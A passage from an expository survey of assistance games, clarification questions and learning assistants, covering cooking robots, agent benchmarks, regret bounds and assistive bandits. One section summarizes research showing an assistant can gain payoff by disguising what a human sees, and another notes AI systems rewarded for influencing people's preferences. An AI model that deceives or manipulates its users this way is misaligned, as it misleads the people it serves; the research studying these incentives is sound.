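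After each of her actions, a language model summarizes her preferences and actions in one sentence and proposes dishes that fit. It also scores how well each dish fits the evidence, and the robot uses these scores as its belief. Dishes that no longer fit drop off the list, and new ones can join at any point, which is impossible when Bayes' rule works from a fixed list. But this method has no explicit leader model to inspect, and Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that scores from a language model are variable and opaque.

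To choose an action *a*, the robot adds up how strongly each plausible dish *g* and each stated preference *l* calls for it:

*S*(*a*) = Σ *w_g* · *F_g*(*a*) + Σ *w_l* · *F_l*(*a*)

*F* is a relevance score, and the designers can adjust the weights *w*. For example, "fruit oatmeal" gives a high score to fetching oats, and "healthy" gives fruit a higher score than chocolate chips. An action that suits several dishes gets a high total, as with the butter in the earlier QMDP example. The robot compares possible sequences of its own and the person's actions, then takes the first action in the best sequence.

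The robot asks a question when

*H* / log *n* > *C*(*t*)

*H* is the entropy of the robot's belief, and *n* is the number of plausible dishes. The left side is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when every dish is equally likely. *C* is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose it falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over six steps, and the robot gives four dishes probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The left side is then 0.68. Two steps after the robot's last question, the penalty is 0.7, so the robot stays silent. One step later it is 0.6, so the robot asks.

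To choose a question, the robot works out what its belief would become after each possible answer, then picks the question it expects to reduce the entropy of that belief the most. For instance, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled distinguishes oatmeal from a parfait.

For simplicity, the calculation treats all answers as equally likely, which makes some questions look better than they are. If three dishes have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, a question that only distinguishes the third from the other two gains 0.47 bits on average. The simplified calculation gives 0.87 bits because it assumes the unlikely answer will come half the time.

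Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in 967 simulated cooking sessions. Each combined two stated preferences with one of 30 recipes that satisfied both, and a recipe took 22.7 steps on average. The simulated cooks made no mistakes, so any extra steps were due to the robot. One comparison method was a language model that chose each action directly from the stated preferences. Another planned from the cook's actions alone, and a third, called GOOD, inferred open-ended goals from dialogue alone.

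| Method, without a list of recipes | Extra steps per meal | Guesses that named the right dish |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only, smaller model | 13.09 | 56.4% |
| Language model only, larger model | 11.40 | 45.4% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% |
| Dialogue only (GOOD) | 13.44 | 56.7% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.90 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions, smaller model | 4.10 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.12 | 78.9% |

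Without asking questions, BALI identified the right dish only slightly more often than GOOD did, but it wasted less than half as many steps. The right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with 90% for GOOD, and its planner favoured actions that suited several dishes. The robot could therefore help a good deal before identifying the cook's dish.

Asking questions improved the robot's guesses much more than its help. The robot asked 1.94 questions per meal and saved a further 0.8 to 1.8 steps, depending on the language model. Each question saved 0.4 to 0.9 of a step, so asking was worthwhile only if answering took less effort than that. When the robot had the full list of recipes and many ways of making each one, questions raised its accuracy from 68% to 95% but could save at most 0.12 more steps per meal.

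One reported result does not fit the others. The paper reports that the last wrong guess in the sessions with questions and no recipe list came within the first 6% to 7% of the meal. If so, every later guess would have been right, and accuracy would have been above 90%.

Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project also tried a physical robot. One wanted a salad but had asked only for something healthy. The robot asked whether the participant would use the pan or the bowl, and the answer ruled out the cooked dishes. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step. Ghose and colleagues did not measure how people felt about the questions, so the penalty for interrupting is a number the designers chose.

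### Whether to ask or act

BALI asks when the robot is uncertain enough, whether or not the answer would change its next action. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an alternative that compares payoffs. An assistant first works out the expected payoff of its best action under its current belief, *V*(now). For each possible answer, it works out the same quantity under the belief it would then hold. The net value of a question is

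Σ P(answer) · *V*(after answer) − *V*(now) − *c*

where *c* is the cost of asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to fetch oats for oatmeal or yogurt for a parfait. Fetching the right ingredient earns 4 points, and fetching the wrong one loses 6 because someone has to put it back. Asking the cook loses 1 point for the time and the interruption, and the cook always answers correctly. The robot can also wait, which earns nothing.

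| Belief in the likelier dish | Fetch its ingredient now | Ask, then fetch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Either |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Fetch |

At a belief of 0.7, fetching now earns 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point on average. Asking guarantees the right ingredient and earns 4 − 1 = 3. Whenever fetching is better than waiting, the robot should ask if

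*c* < (1 − *p*) · (gain from the right action + loss from the wrong one)

where *p* is the belief in the likelier dish. This matches the earlier rule for when a leader should signal through her actions. If the wrong ingredient ruined the meal and lost 96 points, the robot would have to be 99% sure before acting without a question.

Asking also helps less when the robot may mishear the answer. If it mishears the cook one time in five, it fetches the right ingredient 80% of the time after asking. That earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 points on average, or 1 after subtracting the one-point penalty for asking. At a belief of 0.7, the robot would do just as well by fetching without asking.

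The two rules differ most when an action suits every goal. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to oatmeal and parfait, and the next useful step is to fetch berries that both dishes need. Fetching them earns 4 points whichever dish is the goal, so asking now would only lose a point. BALI's uncertainty would be at its maximum, though, so its rule would still trigger a question unless it had asked one very recently.

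Comparing payoffs can also fail, because the robot calculates the value of a question from its own belief, which may be wrong. If it gives oatmeal a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6, it fetches oats and expects to earn 3.5 points. On average it earns nothing, while asking would have earned 3.

### Why a message can remove the need to interfere

Letting a person state her preferences can also make an assistant more honest. The reason is clear from the payoffs in the example from Emmons and colleagues, where an assistant makes an ordinary computer look like a GPU machine. The person's choice earns 1 point if she gets the brand she prefers and 0 otherwise. The assistant later picks a machine for another job, and that choice earns 10 points if the machine is the type she prefers and 0 otherwise. The totals below assume that every preference is equally likely.

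| What happens | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display, she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Honest display, she uses her choice as an agreed code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Honest display, she says which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With an honest display and no messages, the assistant has to guess the type for the second job. With the disguise, its partner gets her favourite brand only half the time. When she can state her preference, she no longer has to convey it through her choice of machine. She can choose the one she likes and still tell the assistant what she will want later.

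The same reasoning explains why, when both sides can send messages, the best joint strategy never requires the assistant to interfere with what the human sees, as Emmons and colleagues proved. Once the two have shared what they know, the assistant doesn't need to inform her by changing what she sees or learn what she knows from her choices. Hiding information from her can't improve the result, because she could have ignored it and acted as she would have without it.

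Messages from the assistant also matter. Suppose it knows which of ten versions of a program will work on a user's computer but can't tell her. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list she sees. If it could send messages, it could leave the list intact and tell her which versions work.

The proof assumes that sending a message takes no effort, but in practice it does. In the computer example, stating a preference earns only half a point more than the disguise. If stating it takes her more than half a point of effort, the assistant can again earn more by deceiving her. A designer who wants to remove this incentive therefore has to let people state their preferences and make it easy to do so.

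Messages don't remove every reason to interfere, because people make mistakes. In another example, one of two command options is better by either 1 or 7 points. A long manual gives the exact difference, and a short summary shows only which option is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who reads the manual picks the worse option 27% of the time when the difference is 1. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and picks the worse option less than 2% of the time. Her average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the best assistant withholds the manual. Neither side has private information here, so a message channel would make no difference.

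### Language models that ask

A language model that receives a typed request may have no actions to watch, so it has to ask about or guess whatever the person left out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about such omissions before it generates an image.

They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They hid between 1 and 15 details from each description and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail and then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

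The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training made an attempt more likely if it recovered more details than average. Most attempts recover the details that are easy to guess, so those details hardly affect the comparison, and training mainly rewards good questions.

| Assistant | Hidden details recovered without questions | With one question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
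| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

The trained assistant was no better at guessing, so the improvement came from its questions. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early, asking fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovering fewer of those details.

In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to reproduce photographs over 456 rounds. They could look at the photograph throughout and stop answering questions at any time. The final image moved closer to the photograph by 0.0160 on a similarity scale with the trained assistant, versus 0.0085 with the untrained one. People using the trained assistant also answered fewer questions per round (2.81 versus 4.90) and spent less time on each round (440 seconds versus 534).

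They also read and wrote more, with 267 words of dialogue per round instead of 195. Training had fixed the number of questions but not their length, and the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of the burden on the user. The task showed everyone a clear goal, and a person who hasn't yet decided what she wants might find detailed questions harder to answer.

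An assistant has no reason to ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with software agents, which carry out tasks such as setting file permissions. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with the goal, the background information or the rules either ambiguous or missing. They tested five language models with four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's tools and context, in 20,160 runs.

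| Instructions | Task finished | Rules obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions under three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% under the fourth. Nobody answered these requests. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average for the same system and task under complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing. An agent can see that a task has no stated goal, but if nobody mentions that certain files are off limits, the task looks complete and the agent expects to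 gain nothing by asking.

The timing of an answer also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the task. For one set of tasks that used software tools, it measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the missing information arrived | Goal missing | Input data missing |
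|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal may do most of its early work on the wrong thing, and getting an answer later won't recover that effort. Missing data affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find the data itself. The groups of tasks were small, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

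In a separate test, agents that could ask questions themselves usually asked too late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates describe early 2026 at best. The results also show a gap in the ask-or-act rule, which compares asking now with acting now but ignores how waiting changes a question's value. A robot can safely postpone a question while it fetches berries that either dish would need, but when an agent builds a report on a guess, the question loses value with every step.

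### When a learned code goes out of date

People and language models already share a language when they start a task. Agents that learn only from reward have to invent one, and what their messages mean depends on the task they learned them in. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) studies what happens when that task changes.

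One agent, the speaker, sees the colour of the goal but can't move. The other, the listener, sees several landmarks and the speaker's message but doesn't know which landmark is the goal. Both receive a reward that depends on how close the listener gets to the goal. At first the messages mean nothing. When a message happens to lead the listener to the right landmark, training makes both agents more likely to repeat what they did, so they gradually develop a code.

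Training lasted 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each, and the researchers changed the task halfway through. In one version, the landmarks changed from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, so the speaker had to describe colours it had never encoded. In the other, the reward moved to the landmark farthest from the original goal. Messages that used to lead the listener to the goal now led it to the wrong place, although the speaker was using the code correctly.

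Performance fell visibly after the reward changed but only slightly after the colours changed. The experiment tested whether a program could detect these changes from the agents' scores. The simplest detector compared recent scores with earlier ones. A second averaged the scores over eight episodes before comparing them, and a third measured how sharply that average was changing. The table gives averages over three training runs, except where only one run raised an alarm after the change.

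| What the detector monitored | Delay after reward change (episodes) | False alarms before it | Delay after colour change (episodes) | False alarms before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 18,424 (one run) | 0 | 4,178 (one run) | 0.3 |
| Average score | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
| Changes in the average | 251 | 11 | 262 | 8 |

The second detector had the shortest delays, but it also gave about 300 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before each change, or one every 67 episodes. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would respond about as quickly. The third detector gave a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its alarms some 250 episodes after the changes are much better evidence that it had detected something. However, it was sensitive to its settings, and averaging over ten episodes instead of eight raised its delay after the colour change from 262 episodes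 to 1,100.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva did not test how the agents could repair their code. The agents cannot rephrase a failed instruction as a person can, so they have to learn again from reward. Even the best detector needed about 6,000 steps of poor results to raise an alarm, and few people would tolerate that from an assistant.

### Should a helper need to be told?

*ColorGrid* leaves out messages because people may be too busy to explain a new goal or may be unreachable. It also criticizes robots that rely on spoken corrections, since someone has to watch them constantly for mistakes. These are good reasons to build a helper that can manage without instructions, but they give less support for making it unable to use the instructions it does get.

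Talk adds little in the grid because the leader's actions already provide most of the information. A follower that copies the leader's last colour earns about 0.9 points per block, compared with 1 for an oracle, and collects roughly ten blocks between changes of goal. Announcing each change would therefore gain about one point, which is worthwhile if the announcement takes less effort than collecting a block. Naming the dish can be worth much more in the kitchen, where many dishes begin with the same steps.

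Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that an assistant needs more than words alone or inference alone to understand a person's goals. People often can't state everything they want. In one experiment the paper cites, they left out objectives they later recognised as important. Some of a person's priorities and limits may also never show in what she does, so an assistant that only watches can miss them.

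Molinaro and colleagues propose that an assistant keep a written record of a person's goals and mark which ones she has confirmed and which it has only inferred. It could suggest a goal from her behaviour, and she could accept, correct or reject it. This would let her fix a wrong inference before the assistant acts on it, but would give her more to read and answer. They have not tested the proposal. They stress that goals change as people work, so even a goal she has confirmed may need revising.

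## Preferences that change every round: what can be guaranteed

A record of confirmed goals helps only while those goals last. Even in ColorGrid, a goal usually lasted for dozens of steps, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the extreme case, in which a person may want something different in every round. Their assistant can't gradually narrow down the goal, as the doorman's assistant did, because one preference may reveal nothing about the next. It can still learn how to respond to each of the person's actions, and she can learn which action gets the response she wants.

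### The repeated game

The game lasts for *T* rounds. Before the first one, nature (whatever in the game neither player controls) fixes a preference for every round. Each round then has three steps:

1. The human sees this round's preference and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not the preference, and replies with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the two actions and the preference.

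The assistant finds out only what its actual reply earned. The human knows the preference, so she can also work out what any other pair of actions would have earned.

Suppose someone at a desk wants coffee in 40% of the rounds, tea in 40% and juice in 20%. She can press a left or a right button, but neither has a meaning at the start. The assistant then brings her coffee, tea, juice, or a tray with half a cup each of coffee and tea. The right drink earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The tray earns 0.7 if she wanted coffee or tea.

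In this game, a pair of policies consists of a button for each drink she might want and a reply to each button. The best fixed pair uses one button for coffee and the other for tea, which earns 0.8 points per round. She goes without juice, because two buttons can't distinguish three drinks. An oracle would earn 1 point per round.

Assistance regret measures the players against the best fixed pair in hindsight:

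α · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned)

The number α is the fraction of the benchmark that the players have to match. For example, if the best pair earns 8,000 points over 10,000 rounds, players who earn 7,000 have a regret of 1,000 when α is 1. When α is 0.63, their target is only 5,040 points, so their regret is −1,960.

### How fast the regret grows

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a learning algorithm for each player. When the players use these algorithms, regret grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4) for α = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. If the players agree on a code before the game, regret grows only as the square root of *T*. In both cases, the average shortfall per round from the 63% target shrinks towards zero.

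| Rounds | *T*^(3/4), per round | √*T*, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The square-root rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Some version of the game causes regret of that order even if the human has only one action and the assistant only has to guess which of two preferences is slightly more common.

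The table leaves out large factors that depend on the numbers of actions and on the logarithm of *T*. In the drinks game, which has two buttons and four replies, the first bound takes about 400 million rounds to fall below one point per round, which no players could exceed anyway. The second takes about 1.6 million. Both figures assume that the constant the theorem leaves unspecified is 1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the factors for the numbers of actions may be larger than necessary. As they stand, the bounds describe the very long run and are of little use for predicting what happens in someone's first thousand requests.

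### Choosing replies that complement one another

Once the assistant has a fixed reply to each button, the human's best policy is to press the button whose reply she likes most. The hard part is choosing the replies. For any one preference, a set of replies is worth as much as the best reply in it, and the set's overall value is the average of these values over the preferences.

| Reply | Value as the only reply | Value added to the tray | Value added to coffee |
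|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.40 | 0.12 | – |
| Tea | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Juice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tray | 0.56 | – | 0.28 |

Coffee adds 0.40 to an empty set but only 0.12 to a set with the tray, because the tray already gives her 0.7 points when she wants coffee. Adding a reply to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. This property, called *submodularity*, means that a reply that adds nothing on its own can't add value in combination with others.

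Choosing one reply at a time can still miss the best set. The tray is the best single reply and juice is the best addition to it, but that pair earns 0.76, while coffee and tea together earn 0.80.

With two buttons and four replies, the assistant has 4² = 16 possible policies, and a program can compare them all. With 20 human actions and 20 replies, there are 20²⁰ policies, or about 10²⁶. To avoid searching through them all, the algorithm first allows fractional replies, such as half coffee and half tea for the left button, which makes the problem easy enough for standard optimisation methods to solve. It then draws one reply for each button at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

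The algorithm may lose up to 37% of the value in the random draw. Suppose there are *k* buttons, and each gives a fraction 1/*k* to the only reply that suits some preference. The fractions add up to 1, so this preference is fully served in the fractional calculation. But if the draws are independent, the reply is missing from every button with probability (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*. The preference is therefore served only 75% of the time with two buttons and 65% with ten, and this share falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, as the number of buttons grows.

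In the drinks game, 63% of the benchmark is about 0.51 points per round, less than the 0.56 an assistant would earn by ignoring the buttons and always bringing the tray. The general guarantee is therefore no use in a game this small, where a program could find the best policy by checking all 16. It is useful when there are far too many policies to check.

### Why efficient algorithms can't guarantee more

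The limit of 63% comes from the *maximum coverage problem*, where the goal is to choose *k* sets from a collection that together contain as many elements as possible. Any such problem can be turned into an assistance game. Each element becomes a preference, each set becomes a reply that satisfies the preferences in it, and the human gets *k* buttons. If all preferences are equally common, the best average reward equals the largest share of elements that *k* sets can cover.

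Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish collections of sets in which some *k* sets cover every element from those in which no *k* sets cover more than slightly over 63% of the elements.

An efficient learning algorithm that beat the 63% limit could tell the two cases apart. We would run it on random preferences for long enough to make its regret per round small, then check how many preferences each of its policies satisfied. If *k* sets could cover everything, at least one policy would probably satisfy clearly more than 63%; otherwise, none would. This test would be a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem, and it would never give a false yes. RP is the class of problems with such methods, so the algorithm could exist only if RP = NP, which most researchers doubt.

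Like the PSPACE result for hidden-goal MDPs, this result concerns the worst case. The games in the proof are hard because the human has fewer buttons than preferences and the replies overlap awkwardly. If she had a button for every preference, each button could trigger the best reply for one preference, and the choice would be easy.

### A steady human and a quick assistant

The players also have to coordinate, since neither can see the other's policy. To do this, the human runs an algorithm that uses the past preferences to compute a good joint plan, as if she controlled both players, and she follows her half of it. The assistant never sees the plan and has to learn its own half from the rewards.

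This splits the regret into two parts:

regret ≤ (loss of the plan against the target) + (loss while the assistant catches up with the plan)

The second part is the assistant's *tracking regret*, its loss relative to a target policy that occasionally changes. Suppose the left button has meant coffee, and a new plan uses it for juice. The assistant must then find the new reply by trial and error. If the plan changes *p* times, standard methods keep the tracking regret to about √(*T* · *p*).

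The human's algorithm therefore has to change its plan rarely. It makes about √*T* changes, which gives a tracking regret of √(*T* · √*T*) = *T*^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 changes and a loss of about 1,000 points, again ignoring the other factors.

Two features keep the plan steady. The optimiser usually keeps its current fractions unless recent preferences have made them much less attractive. The algorithm also uses the same random numbers for every draw, so unchanged fractions always produce the same replies. With fresh random numbers, the plan could change every round by chance alone.

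The assistant has to adapt quickly. It runs a separate learner for each button and updates only the one for the button the human pressed. Each learner keeps some weight on every reply, so a reply that was bad under the old plan can regain weight under the new one. The switch step in Jain and Argall's filter serves the same purpose. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions, what the human did and what reward followed.

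A code agreed beforehand can replace most of the trial and error. The players share a random string of button presses, drawn after the preferences are fixed. When the plan changes, the human enters this string and then spells out the assistant's new policy. For a million rounds of the drinks game, the string would have 40 presses, and four more would identify one of the 16 policies. Her ordinary presses would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever producing the string by accident. A thousand changes of plan would take 44,000 rounds, or 4.4% of the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't know whether players without such a code could also achieve the square-root rate.

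### What the guarantee assumes

The assistant sees the reward after every round. Without rewards, it could never learn whether the left button in the drinks game meant coffee or tea. Most of the followers in earlier cases managed without seeing rewards because the leader's actions already meant something, as when she walked towards a red block. To get this feedback in practice, the assistant would need the person to rate every reply, or it would have to judge accurately how satisfied she was.

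The human also has to follow her side of the algorithm. After a change of plan, she must press the button that the new plan assigns to coffee, even if the other button would still bring coffee. She must also accept wrong drinks until the assistant adapts. A person would be more likely to press whichever button worked last time, so the theorem describes two cooperating programs better than a program and its user.

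Part of the result carries over to people, because the bound on the assistant's tracking regret doesn't depend on where the human's policy comes from. If a person changes her habits only *p* times, and not in reaction to the assistant, the assistant loses at most about √(*T* · *p*) compared with the best replies to those habits. But if she uses both buttons for coffee, even the best replies earn little, and she and the assistant aren't guaranteed to find a better arrangement.

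The third assumption is that preferences don't depend on past play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to *T*. In a version of the drinks game without the tray, an opponent picks each preference after studying everything the players have done so far. The players may randomise, and the opponent knows their probabilities but not the outcome of their next draws.

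For her to get a particular drink more than half the time, some button must bring that drink with a probability above one half. Each button can do this for only one drink, so with two buttons and three drinks, there is at least one drink that neither button brings more than half the time. The opponent always picks that drink, so the players average at most 1/2 point per round. The opponent's least frequent pick comes up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed pair that served the other two drinks would have averaged at least 2/3 of a point. The players therefore earn at least 1/6 of a point per round less than that fixed pair, however long they play.

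With three drinks, this gap exists only relative to the full benchmark, because 63.2% of 2/3 is below 1/2. With five preferences and four buttons, the fixed pair earns at least 4/5, and 63.2% of that is just above 1/2, so the same argument also rules out the weaker target.

Real preferences can react to what an assistant does, even though no such opponent chooses them. Someone who keeps getting coffee may develop a taste for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this case with a decision process in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may then reward an AI for influencing people in questionable ways. Assistance regret also becomes unclear as a benchmark, because it compares the policies used with another pair on the same list of preferences, and another pair might have produced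 a different list. If the person liked tea before and likes coffee now, someone has to decide which taste should count.

The model also leaves out longer tasks, such as building a house, which takes hundreds of actions towards one goal. In the model, each preference lasts for one exchange. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest extending the theory to longer tasks, and to cases where the assistant has private information of its own.

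### When the leader is still learning what she likes

A person's choices can change even when her tastes don't. Someone with a new desk may try several layouts before she knows which she prefers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that helps a person who is still learning what she prefers.

In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among options called arms, after the levers on slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward around its own unknown average. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The human then sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards. Unlike the other leaders, she doesn't know the goal at the start and learns it from the rewards. Regret here is the reward lost compared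 with always pulling the best arm.

Helping is easy if she already knows her tastes and only makes random slips, because the robot can pull whichever arm she has suggested most often. Suppose she suggests the better of two arms 80% of the time, and its average reward is half a point higher than the other's. The bound proved by Chan and colleagues then limits the robot's total regret to 2.5 points, however long they play. An ordinary bandit player, which has to learn from rewards, cannot keep its regret from growing with the logarithm of time.

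The same robot can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose a familiar snack is always worth 0.5 and a new one is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest. She tries the new one first, on a bad day, and from then on asks for whichever has the better record, so she never asks for the new snack again. A robot that serves her most frequent request soon settles on the familiar one. She never discovers her mistake and loses an average of 0.2 points a day.

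The robot can remedy this by trying arms on her behalf. Chan and colleagues' robot occasionally pulls each arm regardless of what she suggests, but less and less often as time passes. Otherwise it pulls the arm she has suggested most often. If she suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other, the average regret per round tends to zero.

### Better learners can be harder to help

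A person who follows the *win-stay-lose-shift* rule learns poorly alone but can still be a good partner for the robot. She suggests the same arm again if it just gave a reward of 1, and switches at random if it gave 0. Alone, she never settles on one arm. If one of two arms gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, she would spend a tenth of her time on the worse arm forever. But the robot can infer the reward from each pull exactly from her suggestions, so it can run the best bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit.

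More generally, the robot can do well only if her suggestions carry enough information about the best arm. For the robot to have at most probability *f* of pulling a wrong arm, her suggestions must carry at least (1 − *f*) · log₂ *N* − 1 bits, where *N* is the number of arms. With 16 arms and *f* = 0.1, that is 2.6 bits.

In the experiments, a simulated human and a robot played 50 rounds with four arms, each of which gave either 0 or 1 point. The researchers used PPO to train a separate robot for each of several assumptions about the human, then paired each robot with every kind of human. The table shows how many points the robot added to the human's score from playing alone.

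| Human's actual rule | Robot trained for that rule | Robot trained for "mostly best record" | Robot that assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly best record, sometimes random | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best. The upper credible limit rule favours arms that might be good, with some added noise, and researchers use it as a model of human behaviour. The Gittins index is close to the best possible strategy in this game, so a robot can barely improve on it. Imperfect training explains the small loss.

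The win-stay-lose-shift human had a regret of 3.5 with a robot trained to help her, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across a dozen learning rules, regret with help tended to be lower when the human's first five suggestions gave more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

A robot that assumed the human already knew her tastes was worse than no robot for four of the five learners. Robots trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm too. But the robot trained for a human who mostly chooses whatever has the best record helped all four learners who had room to improve. It is a sensible default among these learning rules, though it may not suit real people, who might follow none of them.

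In another version of the game, the robot could pull an arm itself or let the human choose. The trained robot first pulled the arms roughly evenly so that the human could learn how rewarding each one was. It then watched her choose for a while, and spent the remaining rounds pulling the arm she seemed to prefer. A robot trained with a human who already knew her tastes skipped the first stage. Her choices always took effect in this version, so she gave up more reward if she used them purely as signals.

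All the humans in these experiments were short programs, and only what they had learned carried over from one round to the next. Looking back in 2026, Lawrence Chan, the lead author, thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting. He still considered it important to model people's learning, but found the value of communicative humans fairly obvious and wished the paper had included tests on data from real people. The paper also does not address how to build a model of learning into a practical assistant, because the researchers trained each robot against a learner whose rule they already knew.

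Chan also thought that almost nobody in AI safety had built on the work, mainly because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models. One follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), extends the model to people who avoid risk and lets the robot observe how variable each arm's payoffs are.

### What an observer can learn from a learner

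*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies the same problem without the assistance. An observer watches someone learn and predicts her preferences, but does not influence what she tries. The paper also covers settings in which her actions change the state of the world, which the bandit model does not include.

It first considers a learner whose average regret per round tends to zero, without assuming how she learns. The observer can predict that her last action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this prediction loses at most one point more than the learner's regret. When there are several states, the observer remembers her last action in each, and the extra loss is at most one point per state. Copying is safe here because the observer, unlike the robot with the snacks, can't stop her from exploring.

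The observer is guaranteed to learn only her favourite. If she chooses coffee every day, she may dislike tea or enjoy it just as much, and watching her for longer won't reveal which. The observer can learn more if she follows the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of the rewards improve over time, because she then keeps choosing worse options at rates that depend on their value. Suppose in the long run she chooses coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and juice 10%, with β = 1. Coffee is then worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than tea, and tea is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than juice.

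Chan and colleagues found that less random learners tended to be easier to help, but their robot only needed to identify the best arm. An assistant that knows only that its partner's favourite is coffee has no basis for choosing between tea and juice when the coffee runs out.

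## Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant can manage by knowing only its partner's favourite option, as long as that option is always available. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) applies this idea to machines that act alongside a person. The machine looks for the best combination of its own action and the person's, without working out why it is best.

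One intended use is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps someone walk. The wearer adjusts her stride to save energy, but the machine can't measure how much she uses. A common approach is to estimate her cost function from her movements. (A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, so both players want it to be low.) The robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* does this, and its estimates for one typical participant settled in about 20 seconds. Isa and colleagues object that such estimates can be hard to compute and sensitive to the data, and that several cost functions may fit the same behaviour.

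### A rule that ties the two actions together

In the simplest version of their game, the human chooses a number *h*, the machine chooses a number *m*, and both bear the cost

*c*(*h*, *m*) = ½*h*² + ½*m*²

The cost is lowest when both numbers are 0. The human can see the cost, while the machine sees only *h* and *m*. It keeps an estimate of the best pair, (*ĥ*, *m̂*), and commits to the rule

*m* = *L* · (*h* − *ĥ*) + *m̂*

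The slope *L* sets how far the machine moves when the human moves. Each round has three steps:

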